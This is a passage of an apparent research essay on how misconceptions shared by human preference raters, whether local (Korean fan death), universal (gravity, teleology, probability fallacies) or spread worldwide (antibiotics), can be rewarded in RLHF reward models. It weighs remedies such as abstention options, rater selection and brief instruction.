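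Schools and national histories are another source of local beliefs. Brazilians commonly credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew in Paris in 1906, with the first aeroplane flight, while people in most other countries credit the Wright brothers, who flew in 1903. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a flight, because the Wrights' machine started from a rail and Santos-Dumont's rolled on its own wheels. When a school lesson is plainly wrong, I expect the belief to be harder to outvote than a superstition, because nearly everyone in the country was taught it.

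Outsiders are more likely to have heard a false belief tied to a political party than one from another country's folklore. The claim that Joe Biden lost the 2020 US presidential election is common among Republicans and rare among Democrats, who have heard it many times and rejected it. People asked about a minor battle in another country's history have usually heard neither the true account nor the false one.

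### Outsiders who guess

Suppose that 80% of group A believe something false and everyone else guesses, choosing the false answer half the time. If A's share of the pool is a, the pool's error share is

0.8a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.3a,

which is above one half however small A is. The guesses add equally to both sides, so A's raters settle the matter. With A at 10% of the pool, the error share is 53%, and under the ideal formula with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 3.3. With A at 1%, the factor is only about 1.13, and in real data luck would matter more.

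Now suppose that a fraction k of the outsiders know the truth and the rest guess. Group A gives the false answer a net lead of 0.6a (its 80% minus its 20%), and the informed outsiders give the true answer a net lead of k(1 − a). The false answer therefore loses only when

k > 0.6a/(1 − a).

If A makes up a quarter of the pool, at least a fifth of the outsiders must know the truth, and if A makes up half, at least 60% must.

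The blood-type theory would be easier to outvote. If 57% of Koreans accept it and 43% reject it, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.14, and in a pool that is one quarter Korean, fewer than 5% of the other raters need to reject it to cancel the Korean majority. They needn't have heard of it before, since someone who thinks horoscopes are nonsense will probably think the same of blood types. But if only Koreans judge the answers to Korean prompts, the false answer's reward is 0.28 higher, enough to multiply its odds about seventeenfold at β = 0.1.

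Uninformed people rarely guess evenly, though. The next table shows what share of outsiders must know the true answer for it to win, depending on the size of group A and how the other outsiders lean. As before, 80% of A believe the false answer.

| A's share of the pool | Uninformed outsiders choose the false answer 40% of the time | 50% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
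| 25% | Just above 0% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 67% |

When A is small, slight scepticism among people who know nothing about the subject is enough to defeat the myth. The myth is much harder to defeat if those people are slightly inclined to believe it.

Whether people lean toward believing the claim probably depends on how it reaches them. The Californians who heard about fan death from a friend thought it bizarre. But in WNYC's *South Korea's Quirky Notions About Electric Fans*, the researcher Kalkstein recalls that Korean journalists once asked whether he believed in fan death. He had never heard the phrase, took it to mean that fans can sometimes cause problems, and said yes. His name then became linked to a belief he doesn't hold.

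Kalkstein was answering a bare question, while a rater who sees two answers with explanations has more information. Still, I can imagine raters making much the same mistake. A model's false answer might say that a fan in a closed room can be dangerous and suggest setting a timer. Someone who has never thought about it will see this as harmless caution and may find the answer that dismisses the danger careless.

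People can accept a truth that seems odd if they have a reason to trust its source. In the experiments in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, 78% of American participants and 87% of Japanese participants first got a counterintuitive question wrong. They then saw an expert's correct answer, along with a reason to believe the expert, such as competence, confidence or the agreement of others. Most of those who had been wrong changed their minds in every condition except the one where Japanese participants were given only the expert's confidence as a reason.

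Raters usually can't use reputation to choose between two answers, because both come from a model. They may instead judge by how plausible, fluent or confident each answer sounds. Letting raters search the web, as the HelpSteer3-Preference project did, should help those from outside the community more than those who hold the false belief, since believers see no need to check.

### Letting raters say that they don't know

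A survey with an "unsure" option gives some idea of how many people would otherwise be guessing. In *Misinformation About COVID-19 in Sub-Saharan Africa*, 19.3% of respondents believed that someone had designed COVID-19 to reduce the world's population, and 38.2% were unsure. The remaining 42.5% presumably rejected the claim. If the unsure respondents had to choose and split evenly, about 38% of all respondents would give the false answer. It would become the majority answer only if more than four in five of the unsure respondents chose it.

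Letting raters abstain doesn't stop a local misconception from winning if the uninformed outsiders would otherwise guess evenly. Their guesses cancel out, so removing them changes only the size of the win. Suppose a quarter of the raters belong to group A, 80% of A believe a myth, and nobody else knows anything about it. When everyone must choose, the myth gets 57.5% of the votes. When the outsiders abstain, the myth gets 80% of the remaining votes, and its lead in reward grows from 0.30 to 1.39.

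Letting raters abstain also widens the truth's lead when it is ahead. If 30% of the outsiders know the truth, it leads by about 0.15 when everyone must choose and by about 0.32 when the others abstain. Filtering out inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, should have a similar effect, because it removes guesses but not misconceptions.

Letting raters answer "don't know" can change which answer wins when uninformed raters lean one way. It removes the lead a wrong answer gains by seeming more plausible, but it also removes the sceptical guesses that would have outvoted a strange local belief. On balance I think the option is worth having, mostly because it lets the developer see when one community is deciding a question, which forced guesses hide. If nearly everyone outside one country answers "don't know" and people inside it agree strongly, the developer can check the answer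 some other way.

### Local truths that sound wrong to outsiders

Locals sometimes know that outsiders' first impression is wrong. The Chinese word "laowai", for example, is usually a neutral term for a foreigner, but *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often describe it as disrespectful. Raters who don't speak Chinese might well prefer that answer, because warning a user about a possible insult seems considerate.

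Outsiders can outvote locals who know the truth if they lean toward the false answer, but not if they guess evenly, for the same reason that even guessing can't defeat a local myth. Suppose that 90% of locals choose the true answer and 60% of outsiders choose the false one. The majority is then wrong whenever locals make up less than a fifth of the pool. If 70% of outsiders choose the false answer, the majority is wrong whenever locals make up less than a third. A worldwide pool in which no country has more than a tenth of the raters could therefore get many local facts wrong.

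Locals don't know everything about their own culture. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they could answer questions about their culture without looking anything up. On average, Chinese speakers said they knew 71% of the answers, Arabic speakers 74% and Japanese speakers 63%. The figures were very high for everyday habits and social norms, but Japanese speakers said they knew only 17% of the answers about particular cultural items, and Arabic speakers only 20% of those about proverbs, slang and language.

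If 17% of locals know the answer to a question and the rest guess between two options, about 58% of locals will choose the true one. If 60% of outsiders choose the false answer, locals would have to make up about 54% of the pool for a majority to choose the true one. On questions like these, giving locals time to look things up would help more than recruiting more of them.

### What native raters add

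Guo and colleagues also tested whether native speakers' ratings improve a model's answers. They collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, had nine language models answer them, and asked native speakers to rank the answers by cultural appropriateness and score them from 1 to 10. They then trained smaller models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers against reference answers, and its scores agreed closely with native speakers'.

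The largest gain was in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whose average score on Chinese culture rose from 3.78 to 4.88. In most comparisons, the native ratings also raised scores more than general preference datasets several times larger. One general dataset raised the same model's Chinese score only to 4.16, and another lowered it to 3.26.

The ratings helped much less when a model started with little knowledge. Mistral 7B's average on Japanese culture rose only from 2.34 to 2.35, and its score on Chinese cultural items fell from 3.03 to 2.43. This makes sense because raters can only choose among the answers they see. If every answer gets a proverb wrong, ranking them won't teach the model what the proverb means.

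Guo and colleagues got slightly better results by mixing questions about the local culture with questions about foreign ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.87 on Chinese culture after training on Chinese questions alone, 4.69 after foreign questions alone, and 4.94 after an equal mixture. The researchers varied the culture the questions were about, but the raters were still native speakers of Chinese. The result is therefore not evidence for international rater pools, since the experiment did not measure how foreigners would have rated the same answers.

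Native speakers also notice mistakes that automated judges miss. *JuICE* (2026), a study by researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, recruited 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh who had each spent at least half their life there. They marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice written by language models. Two people and two AI judges examined each response, and an error entered the final dataset only if all the human validators accepted it.

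Many of the errors were details that would seem wrong to a local reader, rather than simple false statements. One story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals. When the researchers tested ten leading models as judges, the best found only 48% of the errors that people had found. The models were worst at detecting when a response left out something a local would consider essential.

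Automated fact-checking didn't replace the native speakers. A system that checked the responses' claims against Wikipedia scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 means finding every error without a false alarm, and 0.12 when it used Google Search. These scores are a good reason to have local people judge answers about local life, at least until the automated methods improve. I would be surprised if an American knew what jasmine suggests in Jakarta, but the scores don't show that foreigners would have missed the same errors, because all the human raters were native speakers.

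*JuICE* required the human validators to agree, which can't screen out a misconception they share. For example, two older Koreans might both object to advice to leave a fan running on a hot night because they believe that sleeping with one on can be fatal. The researchers also recruited largely from universities, so their raters may have held fewer of these beliefs than the general population.

### Reporting a belief without endorsing it

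A Korean rater can judge very well whether Koreans worry that fans kill people, but possibly not whether fans actually do. The ratings in *CARE* don't always separate these two kinds of question. One example is a question in Chinese about whether it is bad to give a red envelope containing 40 yuan. Before training on native ratings, the model said that the amount didn't matter much. Afterward, it explained that the number four sounds like the word for death and that people consider it unlucky, so the gift might be inappropriate. The second answer is better, and it is true because it describes a custom. An answer saying that the recipient would have bad luck would be false, but raters who cared mainly about cultural fit might like it just as much.

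*Nunchi-Bench* has a similar gap. In one question, a user wants to make seaweed soup for a Korean roommate on the day of an exam. Some Koreans avoid the soup before exams because seaweed is slippery and they associate it with failing. Kim and Lee give a model two points for mentioning the superstition correctly, one point for a vaguer mention of cultural differences, none for missing the issue, and minus one for getting the culture wrong. A model gets no extra credit for saying that soup doesn't affect exam results. The benchmark measures awareness of the superstition, so a high score doesn't show whether the model treats it as true.

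Whether a model mentions the belief depends heavily on the question. Saying that the people involved were Korean raised the scores of two 2024 models on the English advice questions, from 22 to 92 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 16 to 93 for Claude 3 Opus. Both models evidently had information about many of the superstitions but didn't use it without the cue.

A good answer about fan death could say that many Koreans learned to fear a running fan, that the fear is mistaken, and that a guest might still turn the fan off to put a host at ease. Raters who hold the belief may accept this more readily than a flat correction because it acknowledges what they have heard. It also gives outsiders the context they lack. But a model could learn to report only what people believe, without saying whether they are right.

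### Beliefs that express identity

People sometimes know what experts say and give a different answer because of their identity. The US General Social Survey, for example, asks whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. In a 2012 experiment described in the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), 48% of respondents answered correctly, but 72% did when the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution". Adding "according to astronomers" to a statement that the universe began with a huge explosion raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 60%.

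The 24-point difference is better treated as an upper limit on the share of Americans who knew what the theory says but wouldn't affirm it, probably for religious reasons in many cases. I think such people account for most of the difference, but the preface also contains a hint. Someone who knows nothing about biology could guess that a theory called evolution says that humans developed from something else.

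The plain wording is more worrying when raters choose between answers. If everyone who didn't answer correctly in 2012 chose a creationist answer over a flat statement of evolution, the false answer would win with 52% of the vote. If the true answer began with "according to the theory of evolution" and the 72% correct rate carried over, the true answer would win easily. But that rate might not carry over, because a rater can agree that the claim is part of the theory and still prefer the answer that calls it wrong.

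If the attributed version does win more often, the reward model would also learn to prefer answers that attribute evolution to a theory instead of stating it as fact, and the language model might start attributing other well-established facts in the same way. Readers could then think these facts were in dispute, even though each sentence was true.

Developers could instead change the question they put to raters. Asking "Which answer would a biologist call correct?" lets religious raters report what they know about the science without giving up their beliefs. In the survey experiment, the new wording raised the share of Americans who answered correctly to 72%, close to the 74% of Canadians who answered the ordinary question correctly in 2013. On this subject, changing the wording might achieve about as much as replacing the American raters with Canadians, and it would be much cheaper.

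Adding other countries would also help, but less predictably. The National Science Board reports that 78% of respondents in Japan answered the evolution question correctly, compared with 70% in the European Union, 68% in China, 56% in India and 44% in Russia. The surveys date from 2003 to 2016, so the order may have changed. In a pool with the same share of Americans as the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the error share would be about 39% if everyone else were as accurate as the Canadians, and about 51% if they were as accurate as the Russians. A developer who chose countries for variety alone could easily increase the error share.

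Asking raters what experts think works only if the raters know. Many American creationists have a fair idea of what biologists say, but a Korean who had read newspaper reports of deaths from electric fans, and knew that a government agency had issued similar warnings, could reasonably have answered that experts believed in fan death.

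## Errors found in every population tested

TIMSS, an international assessment of school mathematics and science, has included a question asking eighth-grade students whether gravity acts on a parachute jumper in the aircraft, in free fall, under the open parachute, and on the ground after landing. It acts at all four moments. Across Italy, Norway, Russia, Slovenia and the United States, 57% of students answered that it acts only while the jumper is falling. Neither folklore nor party politics explains this mistake. A developer could not count on Norwegian raters to outvote Italian ones on this question, because most Norwegian students made the mistake too.

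### What would justify calling an error universal

Researchers should call an error universal only after showing that it appears in every population they sample, that people arrive at it without being taught it, and that it persists after schooling that contradicts it.

The populations have to differ in ways that could affect the error. Finding it in five industrialised countries with similar physics lessons is weaker evidence than finding it among people with different schools, religions and surroundings. The questions also have to mean the same thing in each language, which is hard to ensure. Teaching is hard to rule out as a cause. Researchers usually study young children and adults who never went to school, but both groups have spent years listening to other people talk about the world.

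An error can meet these criteria without being common. A mistake that 15% of people make in every country is universal but harmless to a rater pool, because the other 85% outvote them.

### Gravity and moving objects

In Newton's physics, a moving object keeps moving unless a force changes its motion. Many people assume that motion needs a continuing push, so they think a ball thrown upwards carries a force that runs out at the top. TIMSS found traces of this idea even among students taking advanced physics in their last year of secondary school. Between bounces, a ball's acceleration always points downwards, because gravity is the only force acting on it, ignoring air resistance. But 27% of the students drew the acceleration following the direction of motion and disappearing at the highest point.

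In a similar question, students had to give the acceleration of a thrown ball at its highest point. On average, 48% of these students said zero and 42% gave the correct answer. The acceleration can't be zero, because the ball's speed is zero at that instant and without acceleration it would stay there.

The next table shows how often students in the five countries gave particular false answers.

| Students | False idea | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
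|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | Gravity pushes up on a block resting on a table | 13% | Russia, 3% | Norway, 24% |
| Grade 4 | A push from the hand makes a released object fall | 15% | US, 7% | Italy, 24% |
| Grade 4 | Gravity can make objects move apart | 43% | Russia, 37% | Norway, 54% |
| Grade 8 | Gravity acts on a parachute jumper only during the fall | 57% | Slovenia, 46% | Italy, 68% |
| Final year, advanced physics | A bouncing ball's acceleration follows its motion and vanishes at the top | 27% | Norway, 14% | US, 38% |

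Students in every country made all of these mistakes, but on average only the parachute error was made by a majority. No country's students were reliably correct either. Norwegian fourth-graders were the most likely to think that gravity pushes upwards, while Norwegian advanced physics students were the least likely to misdraw the bouncing ball.

The setting of a question mattered about as much as the country. When the question was about an apple instead of a parachute jumper, 40% of eighth-graders thought gravity stopped acting once the apple was on the ground, and 36% made the equivalent mistake about a rocket. A rater pool could therefore reward the correct answer when a question is about an apple but reward the misconception when it is about a parachute jumper.

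The parachute error persisted between 2003 and 2011, falling from 55% to 46% in Slovenia and not changing measurably in the other four countries. Teachers probably don't teach it. The evidence that it is widespread is weaker, since five countries that take part in the same assessment are a small and fairly similar group.

### Purposes in nature

Trees produce oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, but many people will agree that trees produce it so that animals can breathe. Psychologists call an explanation by purpose teleological. Such explanations are fine for scissors and hearts, but wrong for moss, ozone and mountains.

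The usual experiment asks people to judge a series of such statements, sometimes within a few seconds, on the theory that haste leaves no time to suppress a first impulse. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) tested physical scientists, who ought to resist that impulse. According to Jarrett's summary, *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors* (2012), the 80 scientists accepted 22% of the false purpose statements, against roughly 50% for college students and the general public. Scientists with just over three seconds per statement accepted 29%, and those with unlimited time accepted 15%. Haste barely affected their judgement of other false statements.

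These participants were Western, and Western culture has long described nature as the work of a creator. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Beijing (*Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, 2017) with 105 students, who rated their belief in gods at an average of 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. Time pressure raised their acceptance of false purpose statements by 14 percentage points and their errors on control statements by 6. The difference between those two effects was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers mention one failed replication of the original finding, so the evidence that haste strengthens the tendency is weaker than the evidence for the tendency itself.

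The Chinese students also accepted substantially fewer purpose statements overall than comparable students in the United States, Canada and Ireland, who accepted more than half on average. Their average was 0.67 standard deviations below that of an American undergraduate sample. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the Americans accepted more of the statements than the average Chinese student did.

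Other groups differ too. Rottman and colleagues cite one study in which secular Jewish children in Israel attributed purposes to animals and people less than Orthodox children did, and another in which Quechua speakers in Peru did so more than Americans. Within the Chinese sample, belief in gods didn't predict the tendency, though with so few believers a link would have been hard to detect. *Reasoning about nature's agency and design in the cultural context of China* found that Chinese adults, most of whom described themselves as atheists, still tended under time pressure to see natural things as intentionally made, and that some of their folk beliefs predicted how strongly they did so.

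Education seems to reduce the tendency to explain natural things by their purposes. Schachner, Kelemen and Zhu found the tendency in Chinese children, among whom it declined between first and fourth grade. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romani adults in Romania and found that those without formal schooling still explained non-living natural things this way, so growing up apparently isn't enough to shed the tendency.

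This error seems to arise without formal teaching, but Rottman and colleagues leave open whether people are born with it, learn it from folklore, or build it from experiences that are much the same everywhere. Some psychologists doubt that it is an error. They argue that a person who agrees that earthworms tunnel to aerate the soil is expressing how worms and soil depend on each other. Rottman and colleagues reply that Chinese adults, who tend to think more in terms of relationships than Americans do, should then have accepted more of these statements than Americans did, but they accepted fewer.

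The objection still matters for rater pools, because rates of agreement with single statements probably overstate how often raters would choose a false answer over a true one. Someone who agrees that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe may only mean that animals need the oxygen, and might well choose a statement about photosynthesis if shown both.

### What schooling leaves behind

People who have learned the right answer often still find the wrong one intuitive. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) reviews experiments in which adults judged statements as fast as they could. They were slower and less accurate on "air has weight" than on a matching statement about bricks, and many answered "false" when asked whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Science professors did better than other people but showed the same lag across ten fields of science.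 Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 young adults with 48 older adults, whose average age was 65, and concluded that these intuitions last more than four decades after people learn the science.

Shtulman and Young then tried to remove the conflict. In one experiment, 100 college students judged statements about life and matter, with pictures shown between the statements. For statements about weight, some students saw diagrams of forces and others saw barbells and scales. Students answered more accurately after scientific pictures than after everyday ones, but no faster. In a second experiment, 138 students received a short lesson that refuted common misconceptions, and they also became more accurate but no faster. The students apparently still felt the intuition but had become better at overruling it.

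A reward model is trained on raters' final choices, not on how long they hesitated. If raters correct a mistaken intuition before they click, the training data contain the right answer, and the intuition does no harm even if everyone shares it. Raters who hurry are a greater concern. Paying by the task may encourage them to go with their first impulse, although few raters have to decide within three seconds.

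### Reasoning about chance

After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, many people expect tails. This is the gambler's fallacy. The next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, because six heads in a row and five heads followed by tails each have a probability of 1/64, even though six heads seems rarer.

The conjunction fallacy breaks a simpler rule, that two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone:

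P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version, about 85% of students chose the second description, which fits her better but can't be more probable than the first. If 85% of raters made the same error, the reward model would score the false answer 1.73 higher than the true one.

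Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. When researchers put a question like this to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978, fewer than one in five gave that answer, and the most common reply was 95%. Their medical training evidently either hadn't covered this calculation or hadn't taught it well enough for them to remember it.

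People seem to commit these fallacies without being taught them, and the Harvard result shows that one of them can persist despite a great deal of education. But the best-known demonstrations come from North American universities. For a wider sample, people often cite Ruggeri and colleagues' 2020 replication of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. Nearly all of the original patterns appeared among its roughly 4,000 participants in 19 countries, though often in a weaker form.

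The replication is impressively broad, but it tests choices about risk rather than factual beliefs. Someone who takes a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 gives up $200 in expected value without making any factual mistake. They may just dislike risk. The replication is good evidence that people in many countries treat gains, losses and certainty in similar ways, and only indirect evidence that they would all get the Linda problem wrong.

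Wording affects the conjunction fallacy, as it does answers to the survey question about evolution. Far fewer people commit the fallacy when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, because this wording makes it obvious that the second group is part of the first.

### Misjudged quantities

For years the polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries what share of their population are immigrants or belong to a religious minority. Average guesses are usually far above the true figure. One possible explanation is that people feel threatened by these groups or constantly see them in the news.

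Landy, Guay and Marghetis offer a more general one. People who are unsure of a proportion pull their estimate towards some middling value, as they do with proportions of any kind. In their model,

odds of the estimate = δ^(1 − γ) × (true odds)^γ,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely estimates follow reality, and δ gives the odds of the value towards which they drift. Take γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, which means a drift towards 50%. A group that makes up 5% of the population has true odds of 1 to 19. The square root of that is about 0.23, so people estimate 19%. By the same formula, they estimate a group of 95% at 81%. The same thing should happen with the share of people who are left-handed, whom hardly anyone fears.

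If this is right, foreign raters could make the answer worse. They know less about another country's population, so γ should be lower for them. At γ = 0.25, they would estimate the 5% group at 32%. A rater who guesses 32% will prefer an answer of 20% to the correct 5%, and so will one who guesses 19%.

Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, reaches a related result by another route. In his model a judge looks at many clues, such as an ox's shoulders and ribs, and decides for each whether it points to a heavier or a lighter animal than usual. If the judge reads each clue correctly with probability c, and the clues count equally, then on average

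judged departure from normal = (2c − 1) × true departure.

With c = 0.8, the crowd's average covers only 60% of the distance to an unusual true value. Adding judges makes the average steadier but leaves it at 60%, and only reading the clues better moves it closer to the truth. Nash tested the model's predictions on 3,053 surveys of forecasts for the US economy and found support for them, including the prediction that the collective error tends to be larger when judgements are more spread out. Professional forecasts for one country differ greatly from raters' beliefs about minorities in many countries, but the mechanism doesn't depend on nationality.

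Mistakes about world poverty need a different explanation. In 2017 Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, asked some 12,000 people in 14 countries whether the share of humanity in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous twenty years. About 7% chose the correct answer, that it had almost halved. A third would have been right if everyone had guessed at random, and people who favoured the middle option would have said that nothing had changed. Most had presumably got their view of the world from outdated lessons and bad news. The mistake is therefore unlikely to be universal, however common it is, because people had to learn it.

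### Judging an answer by how it is written

Raters can also go wrong without any prior belief about the subject. People find a statement more convincing when they have seen it before, when it is easy to read, and when the writer sounds sure. A language model can produce statements with all three qualities whether or not they are true.

Preference data show some of these effects. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers written more assertively. LMArena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, began offering rankings adjusted for style in 2024 because longer answers with more formatting tended to win votes. Longer answers may be better, so the link between length and votes doesn't prove that voters made a mistake. The finding about assertiveness is stronger evidence because an answer's tone doesn't affect whether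 its facts are correct.

Suppose that 40% of raters would choose a false answer if both answers were written equally well. The true answer then leads by 0.41 in log odds. If the false answer is longer and more confident, and this adds 0.5 to its log odds, its share rises to 52% and it wins. In a more varied pool where only 30% would have chosen the false answer, the same advantage raises its share to 41%, and the true answer still wins. Recruiting more widely can thus protect against a bias that all the raters share, provided that it reduces the proportion who hold the false belief.

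Whether raters everywhere have this bias is not well established. LMArena's visitors come from many countries, but they choose to visit and were not sampled from any defined population. Fluency also depends on language, because a sentence that reads smoothly to a native speaker may be hard for someone else to read. Having the same comparisons rated in twenty countries would be more useful for these errors than for the others discussed here.

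### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion

Psychologists have often claimed that features of the mind are universal after testing students at their own universities. Their critics' favourite counterexample is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two equally long lines with fins at their ends. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it.

In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the Müller-Lyer figure to people in more than a dozen societies. American students in Illinois saw a strong illusion, people in many other places saw a weak one, and the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, seemed hardly to see it. Segall proposed that people who grow up among rectangular rooms learn to read the fins as the corners of walls, and so judge the lines as if they were at different distances. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues used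 the case in their influential argument that psychology relies too heavily on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and called the illusion a "culturally evolved byproduct".

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. The illusion occurs in other animals. It works with semicircles in place of the fins, with only dots, and with pictures of faces turned towards or away from each other, which are arrangements people see in every culture. It also works by touch. When blindfolded people traced raised ridges with a finger, one ridge had to be 30% longer than the other to feel equal, compared with 28% by sight. Photographs of natural scenes contain the same statistical regularities as photographs of buildings, so even if people do learn the illusion from their surroundings, they could learn it without carpentry.

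Their most striking evidence comes from nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from birth with dense cataracts. Doctors removed the bandages two days after surgery, and within hours all nine saw the illusion in every version they were shown. Some may have been able to tell light from dark before surgery, but none had seen rooms or drawings. This is a strong demonstration that people can make an error without being taught it.

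The old comparisons between societies are also inconsistent. In the early 1900s the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the illusion weaker among the Toda of southern India than among the English. But he found it stronger among the Toda's forest-dwelling neighbours, the Uráli and Sholaga, than in any other group he tested. Amir and Firestone also report that researchers discarded inconvenient data and left out appropriate statistical tests.

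The dispute isn't over. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* used the Coffer illusion, an image that can be seen as rectangles or circles. 97% of British and American participants saw rectangles first or saw only rectangles, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw circles first or saw only circles. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, a preprint, reports large differences on several other illusions. These results seriously challenge the view that all people see alike. They are a weaker challenge to the argument about the Müller-Lyer figure, partly because the Coffer image contains both shapes, so neither group is making a mistake.

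Amir and Firestone seem right that the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't come from living among carpentered buildings. But their evidence from animals, touch and newly sighted children is about the illusion's origin, and can't establish that it is equally strong everywhere. Similarly, Chinese and American students both see purposes in nature, but not to the same degree.

Rating an answer is also more like describing a picture than looking at a line, and descriptions vary. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that the psychologist Michael Frank and his team compared people in China and the United States and found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. But when participants described an image they had just seen, Chinese participants said more about the background and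 Americans more about the objects in front. Frank observes that the groups tended to differ on tasks involving language and slow, effortful reasoning, both of which raters typically use.

An illusion also need not cause a wrong answer. People who have measured the two lines still see one as longer, but they correctly say that the lines are equal. If raters could measure the lines, an illusion that everyone shares would produce no errors in the preference data.

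### Changing nationality or changing training

When an error occurs in every country, changing a pool's mix of nationalities can still produce a correct majority, unless most people in every country make the error. In the experiments on counterintuitive beliefs mentioned earlier, most Americans and most Japanese first answered wrongly, so no mixture of the two would have had a correct majority. For the ball at its highest point, however, nationality could have changed the result. Among students who chose either the correct answer or zero, an average of 53% chose zero, compared with 41% in Norway. In a pool that was half Norwegian and half average, 47% would have chosen zero, leaving a narrow correct majority.

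The parachute question is a better test of the two approaches, because the false answer had the lead or a near tie in all five countries. Leaving out the few students who chose neither the correct answer nor the misconception, the error share was 61% on average and 49.5% in Slovenia, the best of the five. To bring an average pool down to one half, a developer would have to make it about 95% Slovenian. Now suppose that 5% of people with physics degrees would get the question wrong. A pool in which they made up a fifth of the raters would reach the same point. (The figures come from pupils of about fourteen, and adults may do better or worse.)

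Jarrett reports that humanities academics accepted no more of the false statements about purpose in nature than physical scientists did, while college students accepted more than either group. Long education in almost any field seems to reduce this error, but being at university isn't enough. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey already had a degree, so requiring one would have gained little.

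Companies could also choose raters by how they reason. In a popular screening puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. People who catch this mistake should also be more likely to catch their own errors on the Linda and coin problems. Experiments that mix intuitive and analytical people in one crowd can test how much choosing raters this way helps.

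On questions that require knowledge, a habit of checking may not be enough. Rottman and colleagues gave their students a Stroop test, which measures how well people suppress an automatic response by having them name the colour in which a conflicting colour word appears. Scores had almost no relation to how many false purpose statements the students accepted (a correlation of 0.06). Students who knew more biology accepted fewer (−0.35), as did those who knew more geoscience (−0.30). These correlations are moderate. Biology scores account for about 12% of the differences between students, so choosing raters by a biology test would improve the pool only modestly.

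Giving raters brief instruction may be cheaper than recruiting new ones. The lesson in Shtulman and Young's second experiment made ordinary undergraduates more accurate, and a developer could give raters a similar lesson before they start. The developer would have to know beforehand which misconceptions to refute, because a lesson on weight does not help raters with a question about poverty.

Specialists, too, may hold ordinary beliefs outside their own field. Shtulman and Young point out that a physicist who studies string theory may think about the origins of moss no more often than anyone else. To benefit from specialists' training, a developer would have to sort prompts by subject before anyone rates them, sending the moss question to a botanist, the parachute question to a physicist and the test result question to a statistician.

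## False beliefs that have spread worldwide

Antibiotics kill bacteria but have no effect on viruses, which cause colds and flu. Many people in Sudan, India, Japan and Austria believe that antibiotics work against viruses. This belief is a worldwide misconception, a false belief that is common in many countries because it has spread through media, schooling or medical habit. It differs from a universal error because nobody can form a view about antibiotics without hearing of them, and doctors have prescribed them widely only since the 1940s.

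The origin of a false belief affects where a developer might find raters who don't hold it, though it makes no difference to a reward model. Almost any country outside East Asia would do for fan death, but hardly any country would do for the error about the parachute jumper. The distribution of a misconception that has spread worldwide is harder to predict. It is common wherever it has arrived and nobody has taught people otherwise, and two countries in the same region can differ a lot.

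False beliefs can spread worldwide within months. *Testing the Underlying Structure of Unfounded Beliefs About COVID-19 Around the World* (Brzóska, Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 13,579 people in 50 countries between April and December 2020. The survey asked how far they agreed with claims that nobody could have believed a year earlier, such as that the coronavirus was made as a bioweapon or that vitamin C cures it. In 48 of the 50 countries, the answers formed the same two clusters, conspiracy beliefs and health beliefs, and people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. The researchers recruited through online forums about COVID-19, and about two thirds of the respondents had a degree, so the survey can't show how common the beliefs were. But the clustering suggests that raters who are wrong about one such claim will often be wrong about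 others, whatever country they live in.

### Antibiotics for colds and flu

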